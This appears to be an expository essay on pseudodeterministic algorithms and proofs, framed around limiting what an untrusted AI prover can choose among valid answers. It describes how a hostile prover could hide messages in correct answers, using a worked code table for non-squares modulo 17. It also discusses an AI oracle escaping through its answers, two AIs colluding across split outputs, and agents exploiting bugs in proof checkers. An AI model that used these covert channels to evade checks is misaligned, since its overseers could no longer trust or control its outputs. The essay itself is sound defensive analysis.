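# Why an honest algorithm's unique output does not constrain a dishonest AI prover

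## Valid answers, checkers and the freedom to choose

A search problem is a computational task whose input may have many correct answers, such as finding a route under ten kilometres, a proof of a theorem, or a number with a certain property. Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve and to check, has two ways to tie such a problem to a single answer. A pseudodeterministic algorithm makes random choices but gives the same answer on almost every run, if someone runs it as written. A pseudodeterministic proof is a procedure for taking answers from an untrusted helper, and it guarantees that, except with small probability, the helper can get only one fixed answer accepted, whatever it does. Anyone who wants to use answers from an AI system they do not trust needs this guarantee about the helper, which the existence of a pseudodeterministic algorithm does not provide.

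In *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017) define a search problem as a relation R, a set of pairs (x, y) in which x is an input and y is an answer. Any y with (x, y) in R is a valid answer for x. An input may have one valid answer, many, or none.

One of their examples is finding a large clique in a network, meaning a large set of points that are all directly linked to one another. A procedure can guess a set of points, quickly confirm that every pair is linked, and output the set. It may output different cliques on different runs, and each is a correct answer. Another example is satisfiability. The input is a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and a valid answer is any assignment of values to the variables that makes the formula true. Some formulas have exponentially many such assignments.

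### Provers and verifiers

Finding a valid answer can be much harder than checking one, so it makes sense to divide the work between a powerful prover and a weaker verifier. The prover is untrusted and supplies answers and evidence. The verifier is a trusted procedure that decides which answer to output or whether to reject. When the two exchange messages over several rounds, the process is called an interactive proof.

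*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) takes the prover to be an AI model and the verifier to be a human. In its example, a language model drafts a long legal contract, and paying a person to read every passage would cost far too much for a single piece of training feedback.

Two promises define an interactive proof, and both concern a statement that is either true or false:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, there is an honest prover that convinces the verifier. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, this happens with probability 1.
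- Soundness: if the statement is false, every prover fails to convince the verifier, except with some small probability δ.

Soundness applies to every prover, including one that lies, knows the verifier's program, and has unlimited computing power. (A weaker kind of protocol, an interactive argument, is sound only against provers with realistic computing power.) Completeness applies only to one honest prover.

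A prover has little choice with a true-or-false statement, since it can only convince the verifier of a true statement or fail to. Search problems can give it more choice because an input may have several correct outputs. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) studies models that output an answer and then prove it correct by responding to a verifier's queries. Its main definition assumes that each input has exactly one correct output. Under that assumption, soundness is enough to determine the accepted answer, because ruling out incorrect outputs leaves only one.

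The extended definition covers inputs with many correct outputs. Completeness requires an honest prover that can get every correct output accepted, while soundness still limits only the acceptance of incorrect ones. A verifier that meets both conditions perfectly will therefore accept whichever correct output the model submits. The definition does what it was meant to do, which is to certify correctness.

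A validity checker is a verifier that tests only whether an answer is valid, so it accepts every valid answer. Examples are the procedure that confirms a clique and a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line.

Any verifier must also allow for refusal, an outcome in which it outputs no answer, usually written ⊥. No verifier design can stop a prover from causing a refusal by sending nothing or sending nonsense.

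### Correct answers from a hostile source

A prover's choice among valid answers is rarely worth worrying about if the prover is honest or indifferent, but it becomes a concern when the prover has aims of its own. Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, illustrates this with a story. A genie far cleverer than all human scientists wants to destroy civilisation, and its owner has trapped it in a bottle. It can reach the world only by sending messages through a filter that the owner can program freely. Suppose the owner programs the filter to let through only valid proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with the AI model Claude in November 2026.

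A proof that passes the filter might be valid and still carry an encoded threat that frightens or tricks the reader into giving the genie more influence. Christiano adds that a program which correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI. In both cases the owner gets what the filter guarantees, but the genie chose everything the filter did not test, and the danger lies there.

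According to one comment under the post, the proof checker stops incorrect information, so the owner only needs to fear correct information with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you".

This worry is different from the worry that the checker has a bug, and the checking of Alpöge's proof helps to show the difference. He released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers confirmed within a day that the formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. They ran the final checks on an inert export of the proof so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

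*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the concern behind such precautions. As AI systems wrote more and longer Lean proofs, some people wondered whether an agent might find and exploit a bug in the checker instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless asked to. He nonetheless wrote one of the checkers the volunteers used, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

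An exploited bug would be a failure of soundness, which better checkers could fix, but they wouldn't stop an author from hand-picking a valid proof. A theorem that has one proof has endlessly many, because a writer can take another route, reorder the steps or add an unused lemma, and a flawless checker accepts them all. This is no reason to suspect this particular proof. But the four checks, however well the volunteers carried them out, were never meant to test how the author chose among the valid proofs.

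### Eight answers modulo 17

For example, a prover might be asked to find a number between 1 and 16 that is *not* a square modulo 17. Arithmetic modulo 17 keeps only the remainder after division by 17, so 6 × 6 = 36 becomes 2. Squaring the numbers from 1 to 16 in this way gives only eight different results: 1, 2, 4, 8, 9, 13, 15 and 16. The prover can choose any of the other eight numbers as a valid answer: 3, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 12 or 14.

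A verifier can check a number a without this list by using Euler's criterion. It raises a to the 8th power modulo 17 and accepts if the result is −1, which is the same as 16. For a = 3, repeated squaring gives 3² = 9, then 3⁴ = 81 ≡ 13, then 3⁸ ≡ 169 ≡ 16, so the verifier accepts. For a = 2, the sequence is 4, 16, 1, so the verifier rejects.

The test works because every number from 1 to 16 gives 1 when raised to the 16th power modulo 17, so its 8th power must be 1 or −1. If a is a square, say b², then a⁸ = b¹⁶ = 1. The equation a⁸ = 1 has at most eight solutions, and the eight squares are all of them, so the other eight numbers must give −1.

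This test checks validity without error or randomness, using three multiplications. Even so, the prover can get any of eight answers accepted.

Selection freedom is the prover's room to choose among the answers that the verifier would accept. Its size in bits is at most the logarithm to base 2 of their number, which here is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The unit has a concrete meaning. A prover and an accomplice who agree on the following code beforehand can pass any three-bit message through the checker:

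| Answer sent | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |

The verifier receives a correct answer every time. The prover may also refuse to answer, which makes nine possible outcomes, or about 3.17 bits. These figures assume that the verifier passes on only the number. If the prover's accompanying messages also reach a reader, they can carry more information.

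Three bits of freedom is very little, but a larger modulus gives the prover much more. For any odd prime p, half of the numbers from 1 to p − 1 are not squares modulo p, and Euler's criterion still checks them, now with the exponent (p − 1)/2. For a 2,048-bit prime, a size common in cryptography, a laptop can run the check in a fraction of a second, and the prover has at least 2,046 bits of selection freedom. It could encode a threat like the genie's by writing a 240-character message into the leading digits of its answer and varying the remaining digits until the whole number is not a square. About half of all candidates qualify, so a few attempts are normally enough.

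In satisfiability problems, the prover's freedom to choose among valid answers depends on the formula. If a formula leaves 100 variables unconstrained and fixes all the others, it has 2¹⁰⁰ satisfying assignments, so a checker that tests only validity lets the prover choose 100 bits. Another formula of the same length may have only one satisfying assignment, so the prover can only send that assignment or refuse to answer.

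A prover can also gain freedom when the verifier accepts approximate answers. Amit and colleagues discuss counting the primes up to a given number, where exactly one answer is correct, and note that a user might be content with an answer that is off by at most some constant C. If C is 100, the verifier may accept up to 201 different numbers, which gives the prover up to 7.65 bits of freedom.

### What the bits do not measure

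The number of bits measures how many options the prover has, but not how much harm each could do. Sometimes the choice doesn't matter. For example, a standard method for computing square roots modulo a prime needs one non-square to start, and it runs correctly with any of them. If the number goes straight into that program and no person or other system ever reads it, 2,046 bits of freedom may be useless to the prover. In other settings a single bit is enough to cause serious harm, for instance when the answer decides whether to launch a missile.

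Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, apply similar reasoning to an AI that can act only by answering questions. They assume, as a worst case, that at least one of its possible outputs would lead to its escape and that it would choose such an output if it could. One of their designs restricts it to a short list of permitted answers. On these assumptions, the list's safety depends on whether it excludes every such output, not on its length. A short list still helps because people can examine every entry, which nobody can do with 2¹⁰⁰ assignments.

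Answers that are safe separately may also be unsafe when combined. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine users who are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is harmless, but who want the answer to a question with 1,024 possibilities, which takes 10 bits. If they ask two AIs for 5 bits each, each half may be harmless alone while the pair is dangerous, and the two AIs might work together to make it so. Bits also add up in the modulo-17 problem, where forty separate requests for a non-square give the prover 120 bits.

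So the count is best read as an upper limit on what the prover can select. The limit is still useful, because a prover with only one acceptable answer can choose only whether to answer. The obvious way to try to leave the prover with one acceptable answer is to name one valid answer for each input in advance, called the canonical answer. For the non-squares modulo 17, this could be the smallest, 3, and some algorithms return it almost every time when run as written. But an untrusted prover does not have to run them, and a verifier that applies only Euler's criterion will accept 14 as well as 3. When does the existence of a canonical answer remove the prover's freedom to choose?

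## Pseudodeterministic algorithms: the same answer on every honest run

The usual way to find a number that is not a square modulo a prime is to test random numbers with Euler's criterion until one passes. This takes two tries on average, and the result is always correct, but it can differ between runs. Two runs with the prime 17 agree one time in eight, and two runs with a 2,048-bit prime practically never agree. Computer scientists call this a Las Vegas algorithm, meaning that chance affects its running time and which answer it returns, but not whether the answer is correct.

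In *Probabilistic Search Algorithms with Unique Answers and Their Cryptographic Applications*, Gat and Goldwasser (2011) looked for algorithms that keep this speed and give the same answer every time. They called them Bellagio algorithms, but most later authors call them pseudodeterministic algorithms.

### The definition and its quantifiers

A randomised algorithm tosses coins, so its output depends on the input x and on the sequence r of tosses. Write A(x, r) for that output. Gat and Goldwasser start from a search problem whose answers a fast program can check, and they place three conditions on A:

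- On every input x, the average running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x.
- If x has a valid answer, A outputs a valid answer except with negligible probability. If x has none, A outputs "reject".
- If r and r′ are two independent sequences of tosses, A(x, r) and A(x, r′) differ only with negligible probability.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron (2012), in *On the possibilities and limitations of pseudodeterministic algorithms*, use a more direct version. An algorithm A is pseudodeterministic for a relation R if there is a function s, with s(x) a valid answer whenever x has one, such that for every x

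Pr_r [A(x, r) = s(x)] ≥ 2/3.

Both versions express the same requirement, apart from the exact probabilities. Let p(y) be the probability that A outputs y on input x. Two independent runs agree with probability Σ p(y)², which is at most the largest p(y). So if two runs agree 99% of the time, one answer must come up at least 99% of the time, and that answer is s(x).

The threshold of 2/3 is a convention, because running the algorithm 500 times and taking the majority answer gives s(x) with a chance of error below one in a trillion. Watson (2026), in *Pseudodeterminism and MA != NP^BPP in Communication Complexity*, points out that ordinary randomised algorithms generally can't reduce their error by repetition unless there is an efficient way to check their answers. Five hundred runs may return 500 different answers, leaving no majority.

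The definition first fixes an algorithm A, then requires a function s such that, for every input x and most sequences of coin tosses r, A(x, r) = s(x). Since s depends on A, two pseudodeterministic algorithms for the same problem may have different canonical answers. The condition applies only to A's own runs, so it does not constrain an untrusted prover, who may run a different program or run A and report a different answer.

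### A non-square from repeated square roots

Gat and Goldwasser credit the first non-trivial example to Hendrik Lenstra and Bart de Smit, who were looking for standard ways to represent finite fields. Lenstra's method finds a fixed non-square for every odd prime p, and an appendix to Gat and Goldwasser's paper gives the steps:

1. Write p − 1 as 2ᵏ × Q, where Q is odd.
2. Start with a = −1, which is the same as p − 1.
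3. Repeat k − 1 times: find both square roots of a modulo p, and replace a with the smaller one.
4. Output a.

For p = 17, p − 1 = 16 = 2⁴ × 1, so k = 4 and the method takes three square roots.

| Current a | Its square roots modulo 17 | Smaller root |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 and 13 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 and 15 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 and 11 | 6 |

The sequence is 16, 4, 2, 6, and 6 has no square root modulo 17. Euler's criterion confirms this, because 6² = 2, 6⁴ = 4 and 6⁸ = 16 = −1.

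The same argument works for every odd prime. After k − 1 square roots, the final a satisfies a^(2ᵏ⁻¹) = −1. Raising both sides to the odd power Q gives a^((p−1)/2) = −1, so a is a non-square. At every earlier stage, a^((p−1)/2) = 1, so a still has square roots and the method can continue. For about half of all primes, k = 1 and the method outputs −1 immediately, which is 18 when p = 19.

This argument never uses the rule about taking the smaller root. With p = 17, choosing between two roots three times can lead to eight endpoints, which are exactly the eight non-squares. The problem's three bits of selection freedom are therefore the three choices of root. Following the rule removes all three bits, but someone who always takes the larger root instead gets 16, 13, 9 and then 14, which passes Euler's criterion just as 6 does.

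### Where the coin tosses go

A person can find square roots modulo 17 by squaring all sixteen nonzero numbers, but this is infeasible for a 2,048-bit prime. The standard fast method, the Shanks–Tonelli algorithm, starts from a non-square γ. Lenstra's method therefore needs one non-square to find another, and it gets γ by drawing random numbers and testing them with Euler's criterion.

The random choice of γ can affect which root comes out first. Every non-square γ modulo 17 satisfies γ⁸ = −1, so γ⁴ is a square root of −1. That root is 13 if γ = 3 and 4 if γ = 6. The two roots add up to 17, so either one gives the other, and the smaller is 4 in both cases. The same happens at every later step. The output therefore depends only on p, and luck affects only how long the search for γ takes. *Finite Fields* (2026), which restates the method, describes the general pattern as selecting from the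 complete set of candidates by a fixed rule.

Lenstra's method gives the same answer with probability 1. Gat and Goldwasser relaxed this to high probability, which lets in more algorithms.

In 2011 nobody could prove, without assuming an unproved hypothesis, that a deterministic algorithm finds non-squares in polynomial time. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that Alpöge's proof of November 2026 also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the one in Riemann's original conjecture. Under this hypothesis, the smallest non-square modulo p is at most a constant times (log p)², by a theorem of Ankeny that Gat and Goldwasser cite. A program can therefore now find the smallest non-square in polynomial time, without tossing a coin, by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on.

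For p = 17 this search outputs 3, while Lenstra's method outputs 6, and each number is canonical only for its own algorithm.

### The first point where a polynomial is not zero

Another of Gat and Goldwasser's examples does not depend on the Riemann hypothesis. The input is a polynomial in several variables, and a valid answer is any point where it is not zero. The polynomial may be too long when multiplied out for anyone to read off its coefficients, but a computer can still evaluate it at a chosen point.

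The standard method picks each coordinate of a point at random from a set T. For a non-zero polynomial of degree d, the chance of hitting a zero is at most d/|T|, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. For example, P(x, y) = x·y·(y − 1) has degree 3, so with coordinates from 0 to 9 the chance is at most 30%. In fact, 28 of the 100 points are zeros. The other 72 are valid answers, and different runs will usually return different ones.

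To get the same answer each time, Gat and Goldwasser fix one coordinate at a time. Their method, which they credit to an observation by Amir Shpilka, tries the values of the first coordinate in order. After each one it uses random points to test whether the polynomial that remains is zero everywhere. In the example:

- Setting x = 0 leaves a polynomial that is zero for every y, so the algorithm moves on.
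- Setting x = 1 leaves y·(y − 1), and random points soon show that this is not always zero. The algorithm keeps x = 1.
- With x = 1, the values y = 0 and y = 1 give zero, and y = 2 gives 2. The algorithm outputs (1, 2).

This is the first valid answer in dictionary order. The random test can err only by mistaking a non-zero polynomial for zero, when every test point happens to be a root. With x = 1, all twenty random values of y would have to be 0 or 1, which has a probability of about one in a hundred trillion. The algorithm would then skip x = 1 and might output (2, 2), another valid answer. This is why the definition requires the canonical answer only with high probability.

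### Which search problems have such an algorithm

The polynomial method turns a search into a series of yes-or-no questions, each asking whether some polynomial is zero everywhere. More generally, Gat and Goldwasser prove that a search problem has a pseudodeterministic polynomial-time algorithm if and only if a deterministic polynomial-time procedure can solve it by asking yes-or-no questions from a single problem in BPP. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that some randomised algorithm solves in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every input.

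One direction follows the polynomial example. We run the deterministic procedure and use the randomised algorithm to answer each of its questions, repeating the algorithm until the chance of any error is tiny. If all the answers are correct, they are the same on every run, and so is the output, because the procedure itself tosses no coins.

For the other direction, suppose A is pseudodeterministic and consider the problem of deciding whether the i-th bit of A(x) equals b with probability at least 2/3. Because A outputs s(x) at least two-thirds of the time, the bit equals b with probability either at least 2/3 or at most 1/3. A few runs of A are enough to tell which, so the problem is in BPP. Solving it for each bit in turn gives s(x). This argument fails for an ordinary randomised algorithm because a bit might be 1 in half of its outputs, and repeated runs would give no stable answer.

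Goldreich and colleagues show that pseudodeterministic algorithms can solve some search problems in polynomial time that deterministic algorithms cannot if and only if BPP is larger than P. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that deterministic algorithms solve in polynomial time. Many complexity theorists expect BPP and P to be equal.

But some search problems are easy with randomness and have no pseudodeterministic algorithm. In an example from Goldreich and colleagues, the input is a string x of n bits, and a valid answer is any string of 2n bits that has no description shorter than about 2n bits. Almost every 2n-bit string is valid, so choosing one at random almost always works. If a pseudodeterministic algorithm had a canonical answer s(x), then x together with the algorithm would describe s(x), since a program could try every sequence of coin tosses and print the most common output.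 That description is only n bits plus a constant, which for large n is too short for s(x) to be valid.

No program can check whether an answer in this example is valid. Goldreich and colleagues could not settle whether every efficiently checkable problem that is easy with randomness has a pseudodeterministic algorithm. Gat and Goldwasser's favourite open case was finding a fixed prime of a given size. Chen, Lu and Oliveira (2023), in *Polynomial-Time Pseudodeterministic Construction of Primes*, gave a partial answer with a polynomial-time randomised algorithm that, for infinitely many n, outputs one canonical n-bit prime with high probability.

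### What Gat and Goldwasser wanted uniqueness for

Pseudodeterministic algorithms were first used in cryptography. Suppose a group of users needs a common generator modulo a prime p, a number whose powers give all the non-zero remainders, but nobody trusts anyone else's random choice. With a pseudodeterministic algorithm, each user can toss their own coins and arrive at the same generator. Gat and Goldwasser give such an algorithm for primes of the form kq + 1, where q is prime and k is small.

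This works because every user runs the algorithm on a computer they trust. If one user ran it and sent the result to the others, the others could check that the number is a generator. But most primes have many generators, and that check would accept any of them.

The other use was volunteer computing. BOINC, a platform where people lend their computers to research projects, can send the same task to several volunteers and accept the result only if they all return the same answer. With an ordinary randomised algorithm, honest volunteers would return different correct answers and the comparison would fail. A canonical answer solves that problem, provided at least one volunteer in the group runs the algorithm as written.

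### What recent theorems guarantee

Work since 2025 has made pseudodeterministic algorithms faster and shown where they must be slow. In *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms for Minimum Cut Problems*, Agarwala and Varma (2025) study minimum cuts, which split a network into two parts so that the links between them have the smallest total weight. Their main theorem is that, when the weights are positive whole numbers, any randomised algorithm that finds a minimum cut with probability at least 2/3 can be turned into an algorithm that outputs one specific minimum cut with probability at least 2/3. If the original algorithm takes time t(n, m) on a network with n points and m links, the new one takes time O(t(n, m + n) · log n · log log n).

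Agarwala and Varma first solve a version in which the cut must separate two given points, s and t. In a chain s–a–t whose two links both have weight 1, cutting either link is optimal, so there are two minimum cuts. The algorithm multiplies every weight by n + 1, here 4, and then adds 1 to the weight between s and each other point, creating a link where there was none (here, between s and t). The cut that isolates s now weighs 6 and the cut that isolates t weighs 5, so only one minimum cut remains. In general, the added weights break ties in favour of the cut that leaves the fewest points on t's side, and they prove that exactly one cut is then minimum.

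Neither theorem involves a prover. The user runs the minimum-cut algorithm on the changed weights. A solver could ignore the changes and return the cut next to s, which is still a correct minimum cut of the original chain.

*Pseudo-Deterministic Quantum Algorithms* (Aaronson, Gur and Li, 2026) extends Gat and Goldwasser's characterisation to quantum computers. A search problem has a pseudodeterministic quantum polynomial-time algorithm if and only if a deterministic polynomial-time procedure can solve it when given answers to instances of a decision problem in BQP, the quantum counterpart of BPP. The paper also gives a search problem that a classical randomised algorithm can solve by reading a constant number of input positions, while every pseudodeterministic quantum algorithm must read a number proportional to the input length N. The input encodes a secret string of m bits, and a valid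 answer is any m-bit string except the secret one. A random guess is almost always right, but an algorithm that gives the same right answer on every run has to learn something about the secret.

Neither theorem includes a prover, but the paper's introduction does discuss an untrusted device. If no efficient quantum algorithm for a problem can be pseudodeterministic, then any device that solves the problem efficiently, even an untrusted one, must produce some genuine randomness. This guarantees that the device's answers vary, which is useful for generating random numbers but is the opposite of fixing one answer.

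In communication complexity, two honest players each hold part of the input, and a protocol's complexity is the number of bits they exchange. Göös, Harms and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudodeterministic Communication Complexity*, begin with a simpler task: decide whether at least two-thirds of the bits in a string are 1 or at most one-third are. For strings in between, both answers are valid. An algorithm that outputs a randomly chosen bit of the string is usually right at the extremes, but on a string that is half ones its answer is a coin flip. A pseudodeterministic algorithm has to settle on one answer for those strings too. Göös and colleagues prove a theorem, involving only the two players, that this can require much more communication. They construct a function on n-bit inputs, defined only on some of them, that a randomised protocol computes with O(log n) bits of communication. Any randomised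 protocol that also gives a consistent answer on all the remaining inputs needs at least some fixed power of n.

Watson strengthens this result, again in a setting without a prover. Some partial functions have no efficient pseudodeterministic protocol, even though they have efficient protocols that never give a wrong answer where the function is defined, but may occasionally give no answer. Here "efficient" means that the protocol's complexity grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the input length.

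Watson's other theorem does involve a prover, called Merlin. Merlin sees both players' inputs and sends them a message, and they then run a randomised protocol to decide whether to accept. If the correct answer is yes, some message makes them accept with probability at least 2/3. If it is no, they accept with probability at most 1/3 whatever the message. Watson proves that some partial functions have low-communication protocols of this kind, but have none in which the probability of acceptance is either at least 2/3 or at most 1/3 for every message Merlin might send, on every input where the function is defined.

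That further requirement, pseudodeterminism, applies to the players' verdict on each message. It does not restrict which message Merlin sends, and when the correct reply is yes, the players may accept many different messages. To limit a prover's choice among valid answers, a definition must fix the answer first and then quantify over every prover, as Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden's does.

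## Pseudodeterministic proofs: one answer against every prover

A pseudodeterministic proof has two parties, a verifier V that tosses coins and runs in polynomial time, and a prover P that may have unlimited computing power. They exchange messages about an input x, and then V outputs either an answer or ⊥. We write (P, V)(x, r) for that output, where r is V's sequence of coin tosses.

Goldwasser and colleagues gave the definition in 2017, and Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden (2020), in *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, named its conditions. If x has a valid answer, there must be one valid answer s(x) that satisfies both of these:

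- Canonical completeness: for some prover P, Pr_r [(P, V)(x, r) = s(x)] ≥ 2/3.
- Canonical soundness: for every prover P′, Pr_r [(P′, V)(x, r) = s(x) or ⊥] ≥ 2/3.

A third condition, standard soundness, requires that on inputs with no valid answer, V outputs something other than ⊥ with probability at most 1/3, whatever the prover does.

Little has been written about these proofs. Watson's 2026 overview of pseudodeterminism cites ten papers on running time but only these two on interactive proofs.

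Since s(x) is itself valid, canonical soundness excludes wrong answers as well as valid answers other than s(x). If 3 is the canonical non-square modulo 17, V must reject 14, which is another non-square, as reliably as it rejects 2, which is a square.

Repetition strengthens the 2/3 threshold, as it does for algorithms, if V outputs an answer only when more than half of the runs produce it. This works even against provers that adapt between runs, because canonical soundness holds in each run regardless of what happened in earlier ones.

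### What "every prover" adds

A pseudodeterministic algorithm also has a canonical answer and a 2/3 threshold, but its definition mentions only one program. The problem of finding a non-square modulo 17 shows the difference. Leaving aside small error probabilities, the possible results are:

| Procedure | Condition | Possible outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Lenstra's algorithm, run as written | Pr_r [A(x, r) = s(x)] ≥ 2/3 | 6 |
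| Validity checker, any prover | the output is valid or ⊥ | 3, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 12, 14 or ⊥ |
| Pseudodeterministic proof with s(17) = 3, any prover | Pr_r [(P′, V)(x, r) = s(x) or ⊥] ≥ 2/3 | 3 or ⊥ |

With the proof, the prover can still decide whether V outputs an answer at all, which is at most one bit of selection freedom.

The order of the quantifiers matters. The definition fixes s(x) first, and the same s(x) must then work for every prover. If the order were reversed, so that for every prover there only had to be some answer the verifier consistently outputs, Euler's criterion alone would be enough against any prover that never changes its answer. One prover could always send 14 and another could always send 3, and the verifier would consistently output whichever number its prover had chosen.

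The canonical answer s also depends on the verifier V, so whoever writes V chooses s. This matters for an application that Goldwasser and colleagues propose, in which an authority publishes a prime p and a generator g for everyone to use in Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method by which two people agree on a secret key over an open line. Users may worry that the authority picked numbers for which it holds a trapdoor, secret information that lets it break the system. If the authority can prove that its numbers are canonical, then, as Goemans and colleagues put it, it "had no choice in which parameter to broadcast". But this reassures users only if the authority did not also choose the rule that makes those numbers canonical. In 2017 Goldwasser and colleagues had no specific protocol for this and listed finding one as an open problem.

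The definition also fits models that prove their own answers. A designer could take a problem with many valid answers, name s(x) as the one correct output, and then apply the single-output definition of Amit and colleagues. The hard part would be building the verifier, which would have to check that an answer is s(x) and not just that it is valid.

Amit and colleagues also allow for a trained model that convinces the verifier only on some inputs. If it does so with probability β on a randomly drawn input, its output is correct with probability at least β − δ, where δ is the verifier's soundness error. Canonical completeness allows such failures because it guarantees only that some prover can get the verifier to output s(x), and the AI system at hand may not be that prover.

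### One message and no coins

In the simplest version, which Goldwasser and colleagues call pseudodeterministic NP, the prover sends a single message and V tosses no coins, so there is no error probability. Some message makes V output s(x), and every other message makes V output either s(x) or ⊥.

For example, suppose the task is to find a divisor of 1,001 other than 1 and 1,001. Since 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13, the six valid answers are 7, 11, 13, 77, 91 and 143. A validity checker does one division and accepts any of them.

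A pseudodeterministic verifier can require the complete list of prime factors instead. It checks that the list has at least two numbers, that each is prime, and that they multiply to 1,001. It then outputs the smallest. A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so any list that passes contains exactly 7, 11 and 13, and the output is 7. A prover that wants the verifier to output 11 could leave out the 7, but the product would then be 143. Replacing 7 and 13 with 91 gives the right product, but 91 is not prime.

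The prover finds the factors, which can be very hard for a number with hundreds of digits. V only multiplies and tests for primality, and deterministic polynomial-time algorithms exist for both. But V needs more than a valid answer, because if the prover sent only one divisor of a very large number, V might have no practical way to find the number's smallest prime factor.

Once V tosses coins, the order of events starts to matter. In the version called pseudodeterministic MA, after Merlin the prover and Arthur the verifier, the prover commits to a message before V tosses its coins. Each message M′ must then satisfy

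Pr_r [V(x, M′, r) = s(x) or ⊥] ≥ 2/3.

In pseudodeterministic AM, V tosses first and shows the prover the result, so the prover can tailor its message z to the coins. The condition is stricter to allow for this:

Pr_r [for every z, V(x, r, z) = s(x) or ⊥] ≥ 2/3.

For most coin tosses, then, no message whatsoever gets another answer output.

### Matching two graphs

The main example in Goldwasser and colleagues' paper is graph isomorphism. A graph is a set of points, some of which are linked. An isomorphism from a graph G₁ to a graph G₂ pairs each point of G₁ with a different point of G₂, so that two points are linked in G₁ exactly when their partners are linked in G₂. V can easily check a proposed isomorphism by comparing the links.

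Two symmetric graphs can have many isomorphisms between them. An automorphism is an isomorphism from a graph to itself, and a graph's automorphisms form its automorphism group. Given one isomorphism φ from G₁ to G₂, V can get every other by applying some automorphism of G₁ and then φ. So if G₁ and G₂ are isomorphic, there are exactly as many isomorphisms from G₁ to G₂ as there are automorphisms of G₁.

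The group may be far too large to list, but a short list of generators can describe it. These are automorphisms whose combinations give all the others. The protocol uses them as follows:

1. The prover sends generators for the automorphism group of G₁.
2. V checks that each one is an automorphism, and the prover proves that they generate the whole group.
3. The prover sends any isomorphism φ from G₁ to G₂, and V checks it.
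4. V uses φ and the group to compute the canonical isomorphism φ*, and outputs it.

If any check fails, V outputs ⊥.

In the fourth step, canonicalisation, V converts whichever valid answer it receives into the canonical one. V takes the points of G₁ in a fixed order. It adjusts φ by an automorphism so that the first point goes to the lowest-numbered point that any isomorphism can send it to. It then does the same for the second point, using only automorphisms that leave the first point in place, and continues this way until no choice remains. A standard theorem about groups gives V the generators it needs at each stage, so V never has to list the whole group.

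### Six isomorphisms of a triangle

A triangle with points 1, 2 and 3 has six isomorphisms to itself, because any rearrangement of the points preserves all three links. The label 312 denotes the one that sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2.

Suppose the prover sends φ = 312. V first makes point 1 go to the lowest possible number. φ sends point 1 to 3 and point 2 to 1, so V swaps points 1 and 2 before applying φ, which gives 132. Point 1 now goes to 1. Point 2 goes to 3 and point 3 goes to 2, so V swaps points 2 and 3 before applying 132, which gives 123.

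The same two steps turn all six possible messages into one output:

| Prover sends | After fixing point 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 123 | 123 | 123 |
| 132 | 132 | 123 |
| 213 | 123 | 123 |
| 231 | 132 | 123 |
| 312 | 132 | 123 |
| 321 | 123 | 123 |

The prover has log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of freedom in choosing φ. V does not have to restrict this choice, because it computes the same output from each of these options.

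### A prover that hides a symmetry

This works only if V knows the whole automorphism group. If the prover sends the rotation 231 as its only generator, it passes V's check because it is an automorphism. But combining 231 with itself produces only the three rotations 123, 231 and 312, so V misses the three swaps.

If V accepted this smaller group, its output would depend on φ. Starting from a rotation, V would end at 123. Starting from 132, 213 or 321, it would end at 132, because the smaller group does not include the swap of points 2 and 3. The prover could therefore choose between two outputs. If the prover sent no generators, V could not change φ, so the prover could make V output any of the six isomorphisms. In general, the number of outputs a prover could choose from is the size of the true group divided by the size of the group it reports.

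So the prover has to show that no symmetry is missing. Goldwasser and colleagues use a result by Rudolf Mathon that reduces the problem to comparing pairs of graphs, on the order of n⁴ pairs for graphs with n points. If the two graphs in a pair match, the prover sends an isomorphism. If they don't, it uses a guessing game to prove that none exists.

A prover who hides the swap of 2 and 3 in the triangle is in effect claiming that two coloured copies of the triangle differ. In copy A, point 1 is red and point 2 is blue. In copy B, point 1 is red and point 3 is blue. V secretly picks one copy at random, shuffles the numbers of its points while keeping the colours, and sends it to the prover, who has to say which copy it was.

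The claim is false. Both copies are triangles with one red, one blue and one plain point, so the prover cannot tell them apart after the shuffle. *Some Facets of Complexity Theory and Cryptography* explains that no strategy in the general game succeeds more than half the time, because the prover cannot see the verifier's random bit. The chance of passing twenty independent rounds is less than one in a million.

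When the claim is true, a powerful prover wins every time. Removing the link between points 1 and 3 turns the triangle into the chain 1–2–3. No symmetry of this chain keeps point 1 in place and swaps points 2 and 3. The red and blue points are linked in copy A but not in copy B, so the prover can always tell the copies apart.

V can play all these games at the same time, so the protocol takes a constant number of rounds however large the graphs are. V makes its random choices independently, so a prover gains nothing by coordinating its guesses.

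An honest prover needs no more computing power than it takes to decide whether two graphs are isomorphic. Goemans and colleagues point out that a known algorithm does this in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential.

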